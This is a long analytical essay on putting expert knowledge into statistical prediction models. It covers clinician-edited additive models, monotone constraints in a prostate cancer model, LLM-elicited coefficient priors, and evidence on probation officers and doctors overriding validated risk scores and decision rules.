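Hand-editing changes the model after training. It suits additive models, which have a separate curve for each feature, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors drag, flatten or delete parts of a curve. If a stretch of the curve should only rise, the program uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Suppose four neighbouring age groups have risk scores of 1.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 2.0, and the middle two contain 50 and 150 patients. The middle two scores are out of order, so both are replaced by their weighted average, (50 × 1.6 + 150 × 1.2)/200 = 1.3, and the other two stay the same.

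A prior on a coefficient is the value that someone expects it to have before seeing the data. In the simplest version that Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, describe, the fitted weights β minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j (\beta_j - \mu_j)^2$$

Here μ is the expected weight of each feature, and λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the fitted weights towards μ. Ridge regression, a standard method, sets every μ to zero. The prior does best in the table because it improves all three weights, but this depended on the surgeons' guess of 0.3 being close to the truth. A bad guess would have pulled good estimates away from the truth, whereas a monotone constraint has no effect on a model that already satisfies it.

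### Nine constraints on a prostate cancer model

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tested monotone constraints on American records of 85,432 men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. A gradient boosting model, trained on 68,345 of the men, used 23 features to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment, as 75% were. Strangely, the predicted chance of survival sometimes rose as the stage of the original tumour or the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker) increased. This happened even at values that many patients had, so sparse data can't be the whole explanation.

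The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the other features stayed the same. They looked for features where most of the clinicians expected survival to always rise or always fall, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine features that should lower survival as they increase: age, other illnesses, PSA, four measures of the cancer's stage and two grades of how abnormal its cells look. They then retrained the model with a monotone constraint on each.

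The new curves ran smoothly downwards, and the AUC on 17,087 other patients was 0.77 with or without the constraints. To find out whether the amount of data mattered, Vallon and colleagues trained both versions on samples of 100 to 8,000 men, 300 times for each sample size. The constrained model was more accurate with 100 or 200 training cases, but the two were about equal with 300 or more. Even 200 cases is fewer than nine per feature, well short of Dawes's 15 or 20, so there may have been too little data to show the direction of every effect.

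### What unchanged accuracy shows

The two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, each with one survivor and one man who died, each model orders 770 correctly but the two disagree on 60. Each must be right on 30 of those 60, or their totals would differ. Vallon and colleagues measured this disagreement and found that it shrank as the training data grew but levelled off above zero. Where the models disagreed, the clinicians' knowledge did about as well as the irregular curves it replaced.

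The test data therefore can't decide between the models or prove the clinicians right. A small rise in survival at one tumour stage could be real, for example if doctors treated those men more aggressively in ways the database doesn't record. But the data do support the clinicians' view that survival generally falls as cancer gets worse. When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, forcing the model to predict better survival for worse cancer, accuracy fell at every sample size.

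D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. An arbitrary choice such as the random seed then determines which model the developers get, and the models can behave very differently in a new setting. The idea is close to the Rashomon set, but the paper focuses on what happens after deployment. If some of the equally accurate models agree with experts, developers can choose one of them without losing accuracy on the test data.

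D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural fault, where using the wrong pattern improves predictions on the training data. One of their examples is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. Any model that predicts those images as well as possible has to use the ink, so removing it lowers the measured accuracy. The asthma effect is also a structural fault, because it was a real pattern in the hospitals' records. If a correction doesn't lower accuracy, then the data didn't support the disputed pattern strongly enough to matter. A substantial drop means that the pattern helped to predict these outcomes, and someone has to find out why.

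Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an expert's edit that affects few patients. Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer to edit a pneumonia model that gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. They raised the risk to match that of slightly younger patients, because the physicians feared that the model would deny care to very old people. In a sample of 5,000, the edit affected 28 people, and the edited model misclassified two more of them, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. Wang and colleagues concede that people who reach 100 may have genes that help them recover, and two more errors among 28 patients are too few to show whether that is true.

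### Asking clinicians to choose

Vallon and colleagues also asked whether clinicians could recognise the model that contained clinical knowledge. Six clinicians assessed 36 patients each, or 216 in total. For each patient they saw two SHAP charts, one from each version of the model. Each chart showed the five most important features and their effects on predicted survival. The clinicians chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed. The models were trained on sets of 400 men, a size at which both versions had similar accuracy, and the researchers picked pairs whose SHAP values differed unusually widely.

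In their main results, Vallon and colleagues report that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' SHAP values for a patient were further apart. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). The researchers take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart. But an appendix table shows that clinicians chose the constrained model only 47.7% of the time overall (95% CI 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Their confidence averaged 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

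The upward trend and the even split are compatible if clinicians tended to prefer the unconstrained model for patients on whom the models differed little. The trend is also uncertain, because the regression controlled for the pair of models but not for the clinician, and no two clinicians judged the same patient. The charts may have contributed, because SHAP bars don't show how the constraints changed the shape of the curves.

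### An earthquake model that lost accuracy

In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026), correcting the model clearly reduced its accuracy. Lateral spreading occurs when an earthquake makes wet, loose soil behave like a liquid and slide sideways, often towards a river. The study used 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, of which 42% had spread by at least 0.3 metres. An additive model predicted spreading from the strength of shaking, groundwater depth, distance to the river, elevation and slope.

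Some of the model's curves contradicted basic physics. Shaking above 0.51 g (about half the acceleration of gravity) lowered the predicted chance of spreading, and so did groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface. Hsiao and colleagues traced the groundwater pattern to 21 training sites, only two of which had spread. They suspect that a factor the model didn't include, such as soil type, had kept the others stable.

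They redrew the curves for shaking, groundwater and river distance. For the first two, they fitted a smooth S-shaped curve through the points that made physical sense. For river distance they drew a step, since soil can slide toward a riverbank only if the bank is close. They also corrected the joint terms for pairs of these three features, replacing values that were too far from the new curves. They left elevation alone because they had no clear physical expectation for it and thought it might stand in for soil type or closeness to the river.

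| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, as a share of all test sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed spreading, as a share of all test sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| Importance of shaking | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Importance of shaking and river distance jointly | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Importance of shaking and elevation jointly | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Importance here is the average size of a term's contribution to the score. The joint term for shaking and river distance moved to the top of the ranking, narrowly ahead of the unedited term for shaking and elevation. An engineer would find the new ranking more sensible, but the predictions were worse. The edits corrected the predictions for 56 test sites and made 109 correct ones wrong. Hsiao and colleagues describe the trade-off as an acceptable 4–5%. That figure is right for the loss in accuracy,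 but the AUC fell by eight points.

One of the sites that only the edited model misclassified was 90 metres from the river and shook at 0.52 g, but the ground there didn't spread. The original model classified it correctly because its joint term for shaking and river distance subtracted 3.7 from the score. The edited model added 3.2 instead. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong physical reason, and that the edited model's reasoning deserves more trust.

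The edited model makes more sense for another city, where strong shaking may not coincide with firm soil, than for Christchurch, where the link between strong shaking and lower risk carried useful information about the ground. Random forest and gradient boosting models also learned this link, which points to a structural fault in the data rather than a quirk of one model. The engineers are surely right that stronger shaking doesn't stabilise soil, but the study didn't test the original or the edited model on a different earthquake.

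Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the method. Vallon and colleagues imposed their constraints during training, so the rest of the model could adapt. Hsiao and colleagues replaced curves after training, and the rest of their model kept the values it had learned alongside the old curves. Retraining the Christchurch model with a monotone constraint on shaking would show how much of the loss comes from the physics itself.

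### Priors from language models

Collecting expert knowledge takes time, so some researchers now ask large language models for it. Langseth and colleagues asked twelve model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the coefficients for five prediction problems, 50 times each. They then trained on one population and tested on another. For example, they trained on heart patients from Cleveland and tested on heart patients from Hungary and Switzerland.

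The priors improved predictions on four of the five problems. For house prices, the average squared error fell by up to 7.9%. For the heart patients, the predicted probabilities improved substantially but the AUC hardly changed. The priors made no practical difference on the fifth problem, which had about 27,000 training cases. The researchers also tested shuffling the priors among the features or flipping their signs at random, and concluded that the benefit came from the information the priors contained about particular features.

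However, the researchers had already told the language models in their prompts which direction to expect for the main features, so part of the knowledge came from the researchers. On three problems, the priors helped at least as much on new cases from the original population. This suggests that the priors mainly made up for a shortage of data, as the constraints did in the small prostate cancer samples.

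A stricter test had mixed results. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared language-model priors with the best standard method that pulls weights towards zero, on 18 public problems with 20 training cases each. The priors clearly reduced error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased error on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated. On New York house sales made after the language models were trained, the priors reduced error by 5.8% with 20 training sales and 2.2% with 50, but no longer helped with 100.

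The language models judged the direction of a feature's effect much better than its size, as human experts seem to. In three problems that Zou and Liu built from known formulas, the model they tested got the sign of every relevant feature right and gave every irrelevant one a weight of zero, but its magnitudes were inaccurate. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one, because errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and models from different companies. Agreement between these models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

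Much of the shared error arose because the models' answers tended to reflect how strongly each feature goes with the outcome on its own, whereas a coefficient describes its effect with the other features held fixed. In the hospital's model with three near-identical kidney tests, each test alone would appear to deserve a weight of about 0.6, but the correct weight for each is 0.2. A prior of 0.6 for all three would count the kidneys' effect three times. A human expert could easily make the same mistake, which is a good reason to word the question as Vallon and colleagues did in their survey.

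### Erasing a true pattern

The main danger of these corrections is that an expert may remove a true pattern because it is unwelcome. Wang and colleagues watched seven data scientists edit a model of loan repayment. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, and fell once they passed 8%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five flattened it anyway. One said the lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. The other wanted the predicted chance only to fall as debts grew, and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to reflect inexperience.

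An edit may hide a problem without solving it if other features can take over the deleted effect. Suppose a pneumonia model gives asthma a weight of −0.6 and wheezing a weight of 0, and the two features are standardised and have a correlation of 0.7. If the developers delete asthma and refit the model, wheezing gets a weight of 0.7 × −0.6 = −0.42. The importance chart now shows nothing for asthma, but the model still underestimates the danger to asthmatic patients who wheeze. Editing without refitting avoids this transfer but keeps any effect the other features had already absorbed. In Christchurch, elevation may still be acting as a proxy for the missing soil type.

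Edits can also contain value judgements that look like facts. A physician working with Wang and colleagues edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings, even though the lowest were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case. That preference is sensible, but lowering the treatment threshold would express it more openly. If the hospital later lowers the threshold for the same reason, it will have adjusted for the same concern twice.

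Defenders of editing reply that developers can record and test their changes. GAM Changer saves every edit as a separate version with the time and reason, and users can undo any of them. It also shows how accuracy changes for the affected patients and which groups they belong to. An auditor could then see that one data scientist flattened the debt curve for fairness, not because the data were wrong. Wang and colleagues admit that people could still introduce bias or manipulate a model despite these safeguards. Judging whether an edit is correct also requires evidence from outside the log.

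D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that could supply some of this evidence. Developers can measure accuracy separately in subgroups, test the model on data from a different setting, or change one fact about a case and see whether the prediction changes as it should. The last test only checks that the model's predictions agree with the expert's judgement. Data from a different setting are more informative, but only if the suspected confounder works differently there. A second hospital that treats asthmatic patients in the same way would therefore not be suitable. For the Christchurch model, the most useful test would be to add soil type to the original data. If strong shaking then stopped appearing protective, the engineers would have found the missing cause and might not need to edit the curve.

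## What happened when probation and prison staff overrode validated risk scores?

Probation officers and prison staff usually override a score for one person at a time instead of changing the model. Long before such scores were common, Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas and found almost none in which the clinicians predicted better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) put the formulas' advantage at 13% in its strictest selection of studies.

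These averages are modest, and they mostly compare clinicians' unaided judgement with a formula used alone. Probation and prison officers see the score first and override it only in some cases, so they could in principle keep the formula's accuracy and add to it. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, mention a person with a high score who is physically incapacitated. An officer would be right to lower that person's risk level. Researchers can check whether overrides are usually this sensible, because probation agencies can count new arrests among everyone they supervise, whereas bail judges never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released.

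### The loss of accuracy

In 2025, *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* covered 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the original risk levels had an AUC of 0.674 (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711), and the levels staff chose instead had an AUC of 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over chance for these people.

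*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) is one of the largest studies. It covers 259,571 people under American federal supervision whose officers first assessed them between August 2012 and July 2017 with the PCRA, a risk score with 15 predictors and four risk levels. The outcome was any new arrest within two years, except for technical violations. Officers overrode the risk level of 27,480 people, or 10.6%, and raised it in about 99% of these cases.

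| Type of override | People | AUC, original levels | AUC, adjusted levels | Share in the highest level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 62% |
| Policy, sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 93% |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 70% |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 31% |

Accuracy fell for every type of override, including the discretionary ones, which are the real test of officers' judgement.

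### Counting a feature twice

Cohen and colleagues coded the officers' reasons for 11,502 of the discretionary overrides. Officers most often cited substance abuse (25.1% of these overrides), followed by mental health problems (14.2%), then non-compliance and a violent history or propensity (12.4% each). Over half of the reasons concerned factors that the PCRA already scores, such as drug problems, criminal history, employment and antisocial friends.

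An officer who raises someone's level for one of these reasons may be counting the same feature twice. Suppose drug problems double the odds of a new arrest, and a man who has them would otherwise have a 10% risk. They raise his odds from 1/9 to 2/9, and his score already reflects the resulting 18% risk. If his officer doubles the odds again because of the drugs, the estimate becomes 31%.

Some officers evidently thought the score gave drug problems too little weight, since their notes described extensive addictions and failures to seek treatment. But if officers had generally been correcting weights that were too low, their discretionary overrides should have raised the AUC. Cohen and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for each override reason, so overrides for drug problems might have been more accurate than the rest.

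Experts often misreport how much they rely on a feature, so their written reasons are imperfect evidence of double counting. In *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) instead looked at which of 597 young people in Québec received overrides. Their clinicians used the YLS/CMI, a risk score for people aged 12 to 18. Upward overrides were more common among those with worse scores for criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes, all of which already counted towards the total. The overrides did not make the tool more accurate.

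Staff make some overrides to manage a case, not to predict reoffending. Of the reasons given for federal overrides, 8.9% concerned location monitoring, which takes a lot of an officer's time whether or not the person is likely to reoffend. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2023) analysed the records of 15,744 offenders in Québec and concluded that overrides come from a perceived gap between predicting risk and managing it. An officer who raises a man's risk level to get time for extra visits hasn't misjudged him, but researchers who test adjusted levels against arrests will count the change as a prediction.

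### What the AUC can show about an override

Most of the fall in AUC for sex-offence overrides follows from the policy of putting these people in the highest risk level. If an agency puts everyone in that level, every pair of people ties, and a tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 whoever the people are. Federal officers put 93% of this group in the highest level. Even if none of the other 819 people had been rearrested, the AUC could have reached only 0.54.

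The result is therefore evidence against the policy but not against officers' judgement of individuals. The policy discarded useful information, since 6.5% of people in this group who had scored low were arrested again, compared with 25.0% of those who had scored moderate. Cohen and colleagues explained in 2016 that officers were supposed to start sex offenders at the highest level as a precaution, investigate them, and then move the less dangerous ones down. The courts later changed the policy, and officers now finish the investigation before assigning a level.

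The AUC has a different weakness as a test of discretionary overrides. It compares overridden people only with one another. If officers had moved each of them up one level, their order would have stayed the same and so would the AUC, even if nobody deserved the move. Testing whether they deserved it requires comparing them with people whose level the officers did not change.

The 2016 study by Cohen and colleagues makes this comparison for 58,524 people whom officers assessed in 2012 and 2013. Its sample probably overlaps heavily with that of the 2020 study, so the two studies are not independent. The table shows how many people were rearrested within a year.

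| Original level | No override | Raised to low/moderate | Raised to moderate | Raised to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | | | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | | | |

People whom officers moved from low to high risk were arrested at almost the same rate as low scorers whom officers left alone, and at about an eighth of the rate of people who scored high. Based on the study's counts, the AUC for all 58,524 people was about 0.70 with the original risk levels and 0.67 with the adjusted ones. The overall drop was small because officers overrode only 9% of the scores.

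### A matched comparison that needs care

In the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues also matched people whose risk levels officers had overridden with people in the same judicial district who had no override and were similar in PCRA score, age, sex and race. They report that the people with overrides had about 60% lower odds of a new arrest. This sounds as if officers picked out the safest people and raised their risk levels.

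However, the regression behind this figure appears to control for the adjusted level, not the original one. Cohen and colleagues merged the two lowest levels in the sex-offence analysis because almost nobody remained at low risk after an override, although 5,596 people in that group had originally scored low. For discretionary overrides, the coefficients also imply arrest rates of about 10%, 8%, 18% and 22% from the lowest level to the highest. These are close to the actual rates by adjusted level (9.7%, 7.6%, 18.1% and 21.7%) but not to those by original level (7.4%, 20.6%, 29.3% and 18.8%).

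The regression therefore compares a man whom an officer moved from low to high with people whose scores were high without an override. He would have lower odds of arrest than they do even if the officer had chosen him at random. The matching gave the two groups similar scores, but comparing people at the same adjusted level undoes that similarity.

The same coefficients allow a fairer comparison. People without an override keep their original level, so the regression gives their arrest rate at each level. For example, the odds for matched people at low/moderate are 0.07 × 3.00 = 0.21, a rate of 0.21/1.21, or 17%. The last two columns of the table are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

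| Original level | New arrest, discretionary override | New arrest, matched people without an override | The same, one level higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 7% | 17% |
| Low/moderate | 21% | 17% | 27% |
| Moderate | 29% | 27% | 37% |

Officers seem to have known something that the score didn't capture. At the low/moderate and moderate risk levels, people whose scores they overrode had arrest rates two to four percentage points higher than matched people at the same level. But moving someone up a level implies a difference of about ten points. The officers' adjustments were mostly in the right direction but much too large, as Dawes's account of experts would predict.

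### Could closer supervision hide good judgement?

A correct upward override can look like a mistake, because the extra attention that follows could keep the person from reoffending. In the 2016 study, low scorers whom officers had raised to high risk had 3.1 contacts a month with their officers, compared with 1.1 for low scorers without an override. Of the low scorers with any upward override, 55% received treatment that the probation office paid for, compared with 10% of those without an override.

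In 2020, Cohen and colleagues rejected this explanation because 15.0% of overridden people had a new arrest under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures count the same arrests among the same 27,480 people, so they would be equal whether or not supervision had prevented any arrests.

The contact records give a better answer. High scorers whose level officers left alone had 3.3 contacts a month, about as many as the low scorers whom officers had raised to high. Yet 32.0% of the high scorers had a new arrest, compared with 4.2% of the raised group. Supervision can't plausibly explain that gap, although treatment differed between the groups, mainly because so many of the raised people were sex offenders. Supervision could still have hidden a smaller difference in risk between the raised group and other low scorers. Without the extra contacts, perhaps 6% of the raised group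 would have had a new arrest, and the officers would then have been right that this group was riskier.

Evidence on whether closer supervision prevents arrests is conflicting. According to the subtitle of *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* (Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp, 2016), a federal policy for low-risk people changed supervision practices "without Compromising Community Safety". This would suggest that the amount of supervision makes little difference for people with low risk scores.

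Assamidanov and Powell's *Striking a Balance* (2023) is more favourable to overrides, concluding from parole records in Georgia that officers can identify people who benefit from stricter supervision. The state's risk score runs from 1 to 10 and is used to recommend standard, high or specialised supervision. The study covered 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off between two levels. Within three years, 62% of those supervised at the recommended level had a new arrest, compared with 55% of those whose officers chose a higher level and 63% of those whose officers chose a lower one. With various statistical controls, upward overrides were associated with an arrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, and downward overrides with no significant difference.

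Their argument depends partly on the random assignment of parole officers to parolees. But their regression compares parolees with and without an override, and officers did not choose whom to override at random. The parolees whose risk level officers raised had served longer in prison (2.5 years against 1.7) and had more convictions for violence, but fewer arrests for drug offences. Random assignment would have helped if the regression had instead compared the parolees of officers who override often with those of officers who rarely do.

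Assamidanov and Powell reply that officers give upward overrides to people they consider more dangerous, so the benefit of supervision should be larger than the figures suggest. This assumes that the officers were right about who was more likely to be arrested again, which is the point in dispute. A man who served a long sentence for one violent crime may worry his officer more than a drug user who served many short sentences, yet be less likely to be arrested again. The results are therefore consistent with effective supervision, but also with officers giving upward overrides to the wrong people.

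### Serious harm

A count of arrests gives shoplifting and rape the same weight. An officer may put a man at the highest level because the crime he might commit would be terrible, even if it is unlikely. That officer could agree with the predicted chance of arrest and still want closer supervision.

Studies that measure serious crimes have tested part of this defence. In the 2016 federal data, 0.6% of low scorers were arrested for a violent offence within a year, and the rate was the same for those officers left at low and those they raised to high. Among high scorers, the rate was 8.7%. Violent arrests include sexual assaults, but the study did not report these separately.

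Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, did count sexual reoffending. They used Canadian records of 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes and 24,245 convicted of other crimes. Staff had assessed all of them with a general risk score called the LS/CMI. Without overrides, the score predicted new sexual offences by sex offenders with an AUC of 0.74, even though its designers had not built it for that group. Assessors overrode 35.1% of the sex offenders' scores and 15.1% of the others', usually upward. According to the 2020 review by Cohen and colleagues, the overrides reduced accuracy for every measure of reoffending. Wormith and colleagues found that the loss was greatest for sex offenders, and that assessors had relied partly on characteristics unrelated to risk.

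Minnesota uses a score designed specifically to predict sexual reoffending. Before a sex offender leaves prison, a committee that includes the warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist assigns a risk level, which determines how widely the authorities notify the community. The committee sees the score but can also consider other facts, such as a stated intention to reoffend or a disabling illness. Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque studied 650 sex offenders who left prison in 2012, according to Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*. The committees overrode the score in about half of the cases. In a subsample of 441, the committees' risk levels predicted new sex offences significantly less well than the levels the score recommended. The estimate is imprecise because only 26 of the 650 people were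 arrested for a new sex offence within four years. Notifying the community might also have prevented some offences.

None of these studies shows that it is wrong to supervise someone with a 4% chance of committing a grave crime more closely than someone with a 20% chance of committing a minor one. But an agency can set separate supervision rules for grave crimes without labelling people as high risk when they aren't. The score would then still distinguish between people covered by those rules.

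### Adults and young people in other agencies

Results elsewhere broadly agree with the federal ones. Orton and colleagues' Ontario study is the largest of the Canadian studies here. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined Canadian adults on probation or released from custody. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) examined young people in Ohio. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,259 young people assessed with the YLS/CMI.

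| Study | People | Share overridden | Direction | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% upward | Generally lower |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% upward | Lower among those overridden |
| McCafferty | 11,008 | 7% | | Lower, but not significantly |
| Parent and colleagues | 597 | 32.5% | 93% upward | No improvement |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 1,259 | 10.8% | | No better than chance among those overridden |

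None of these studies found that overrides improved accuracy, though override rates ranged from 6.5% to 32.5% of cases. Accuracy fell even in the study with the lowest rate, where staff might be expected to save overrides for clear cases. Like the federal AUCs, the results among overridden people don't show whether those people differed from others with the same score.

Some of the researchers had a stake in the scores. Stephen Wormith, who worked on two of the Canadian studies, received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI, and Duwe helped to develop the Minnesota score. The federal studies' lead author works for the office that administers the PCRA. Powell, by contrast, found overrides beneficial, and he works for the Georgia department whose officers made them. These interests are a reason for independent replications, but they can't easily explain the arrest rates in the federal tables.

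### Upward and downward overrides

Because most overrides are upward, pooled results provide little information about downward ones. Guay and Parent's sample was unusual, with 144 downward overrides and 93 upward, and they found that the two kinds produced different results.

The federal data suggest that officers may judge better when they lower a risk level. In the 2020 study, 175 people were at the low level after a discretionary override, so they must all have come from a higher level. About 17% of matched people at low/moderate, the next level up, had a new arrest, so at least 30 of the 175 would be expected to have one. Only 17 (9.7%) did. Officers had apparently recognised that these people were safer than their scores implied, and most had no new arrest under a lower level of supervision.

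The group is tiny, and some members may have scored only just above the cut-off, where arrest rates are probably lower than the average for the level. The earlier federal sample gives weaker support. Among 82 people whom officers moved down by one level, six had a new arrest within a year. Their original levels predicted about 11 arrests, and their new levels about five. In Georgia, where downward overrides were much more common, officers showed no such skill. Among people whose recommended level was high supervision, 62.4% of those whom officers moved to a lower level had a new arrest, compared with 63.3% of those whose officers followed the recommendation.

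Incentives may explain the federal pattern. If an officer lowers someone's risk level and that person then commits a serious crime, people will blame the officer, so the officer needs a strong reason to lower it. An officer who raises the level of someone who would never have reoffended doesn't risk blame, because nobody can see the mistake.

A ban on overrides would also prevent the useful ones. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might respond by supervising low scorers more closely anyway, or by manipulating the assessment answers to get the level they want. They recommend using overrides sparingly and note that developers have suggested limiting them to 10%, or even 2% to 3%, of assessments. Duwe and Rocque suggest restricting how far an override can depart from the score. In the federal system, a one-level limit would have stopped officers from moving people from low to high, as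 they did with 47% of the low scorers they overrode.

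## What happened when clinicians set aside validated decision rules?

Doctors have done better against validated scores than probation officers have, at least in diagnosis. Medical scores are often used as decision rules, which recommend a test, a treatment or discharge depending on whether a patient's score is above or below a threshold. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, found 31 studies that applied both clinicians' judgement and a rule to the same patients. The studies covered 13 conditions, including sore throats, ankle fractures and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

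Sanders and colleagues measured the share of patients whom the clinician or the rule cleared, meaning classified as free of the disease, because these patients may avoid further tests. They also measured the share of cleared patients who had the disease. If a rule clears 500 of 1,000 patients and 10 of those 500 have a clot, 50% of patients may avoid further tests and the rate of missed diagnoses is 2%.

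The studies contained 46 comparisons, which break down as follows.

| Missed diagnoses, rule against clinicians | Comparisons | Rule cleared more patients | About the same | Rule cleared fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule missed fewer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Similar | 36 | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Rule missed more | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In 46 comparisons, no rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than the clinicians did. The rule did better on one measure without doing worse on the other in 9 comparisons, and the clinicians did so in 16. In 4, one side missed fewer diagnoses but cleared fewer patients. The remaining 17 showed no clear difference on either measure.

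A comparison counts as "similar" when the difference was not statistically significant, and differences in small studies rarely are. One such comparison comes from a study of 119 hospital patients, in which doctors missed 4 of the 11 cases of active tuberculosis and the rule missed none. One of the nine comparisons that favour a rule included only 18 people with injured ankles, three of whom had fractures.

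Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences between doctors and decision rules come from the thresholds they use. In a 2005 study of 607 emergency patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, doctors cleared 73%, and 6.3% of those had an embolism. The Wells score, which gives points for signs such as a fast pulse, cleared 54% at its lower threshold, and 4.0% of those had an embolism. At a higher threshold it cleared 74%, and 5.5% of those had an embolism, almost the same as for the doctors. The doctors were judging whether some other diagnosis was at least as likely as an embolism. The Wells score includes a similar question, so one subjective item did about as well as the whole score.

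The studies' methods could have favoured either the clinicians or the rules. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, clinicians recorded their findings on a structured form. The form could include the rule's own features, and using it may have made the clinicians more accurate than usual. But researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards, perhaps knowing who had the disease. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

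David Schriger and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a survey of one journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. According to the abstract in JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017), they examined 2,060 research articles and found 171 that tested an aid to doctors' decisions, which could be a single laboratory test or a formal rule. Only 15 of the 131 prospective studies compared the aid with unaided doctors. They added six comparisons published elsewhere, and the aid was superior in two of the 21.

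ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018) identifies the two as the Canadian C-Spine Rule for neck injuries and a neural network for chest pain that was too unwieldy for widespread use. Six aids did clearly worse than doctors. The article cautions that some of the ties may reflect weak studies, and that the untested aids may still be reliable. Schriger's survey isn't fully independent of Sanders and colleagues' work, which included several studies from the same journal and period.

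*Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023) argues from this record that most rules have never been compared with doctors' judgement, which is the comparison that matters. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) also calls this comparison vital and relays advice to repeat it in several settings, since a rule may outperform doctors in one setting but not in another.

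### Blood clots and children's head injuries

The most informative comparisons are large ones in which doctors committed to a judgement before anyone knew the diagnosis. In 2013, Penaloza and colleagues published such a comparison on 1,038 emergency patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, 31% of whom had an embolism. Sanders and colleagues report the results.

| Method | Patients cleared | Cleared patients who had an embolism |
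|---|---|---|
| Doctors' overall impression | 43% | 7.6% |
| Wells score | 47% | 12.6% |
| Revised Geneva score | 26% | 13.0% |

The revised Geneva score missed about as many emboli as the doctors did, roughly 35, but would have sent many more people for further tests. The Wells score cleared slightly more patients than the doctors did and missed nearly twice as many emboli.

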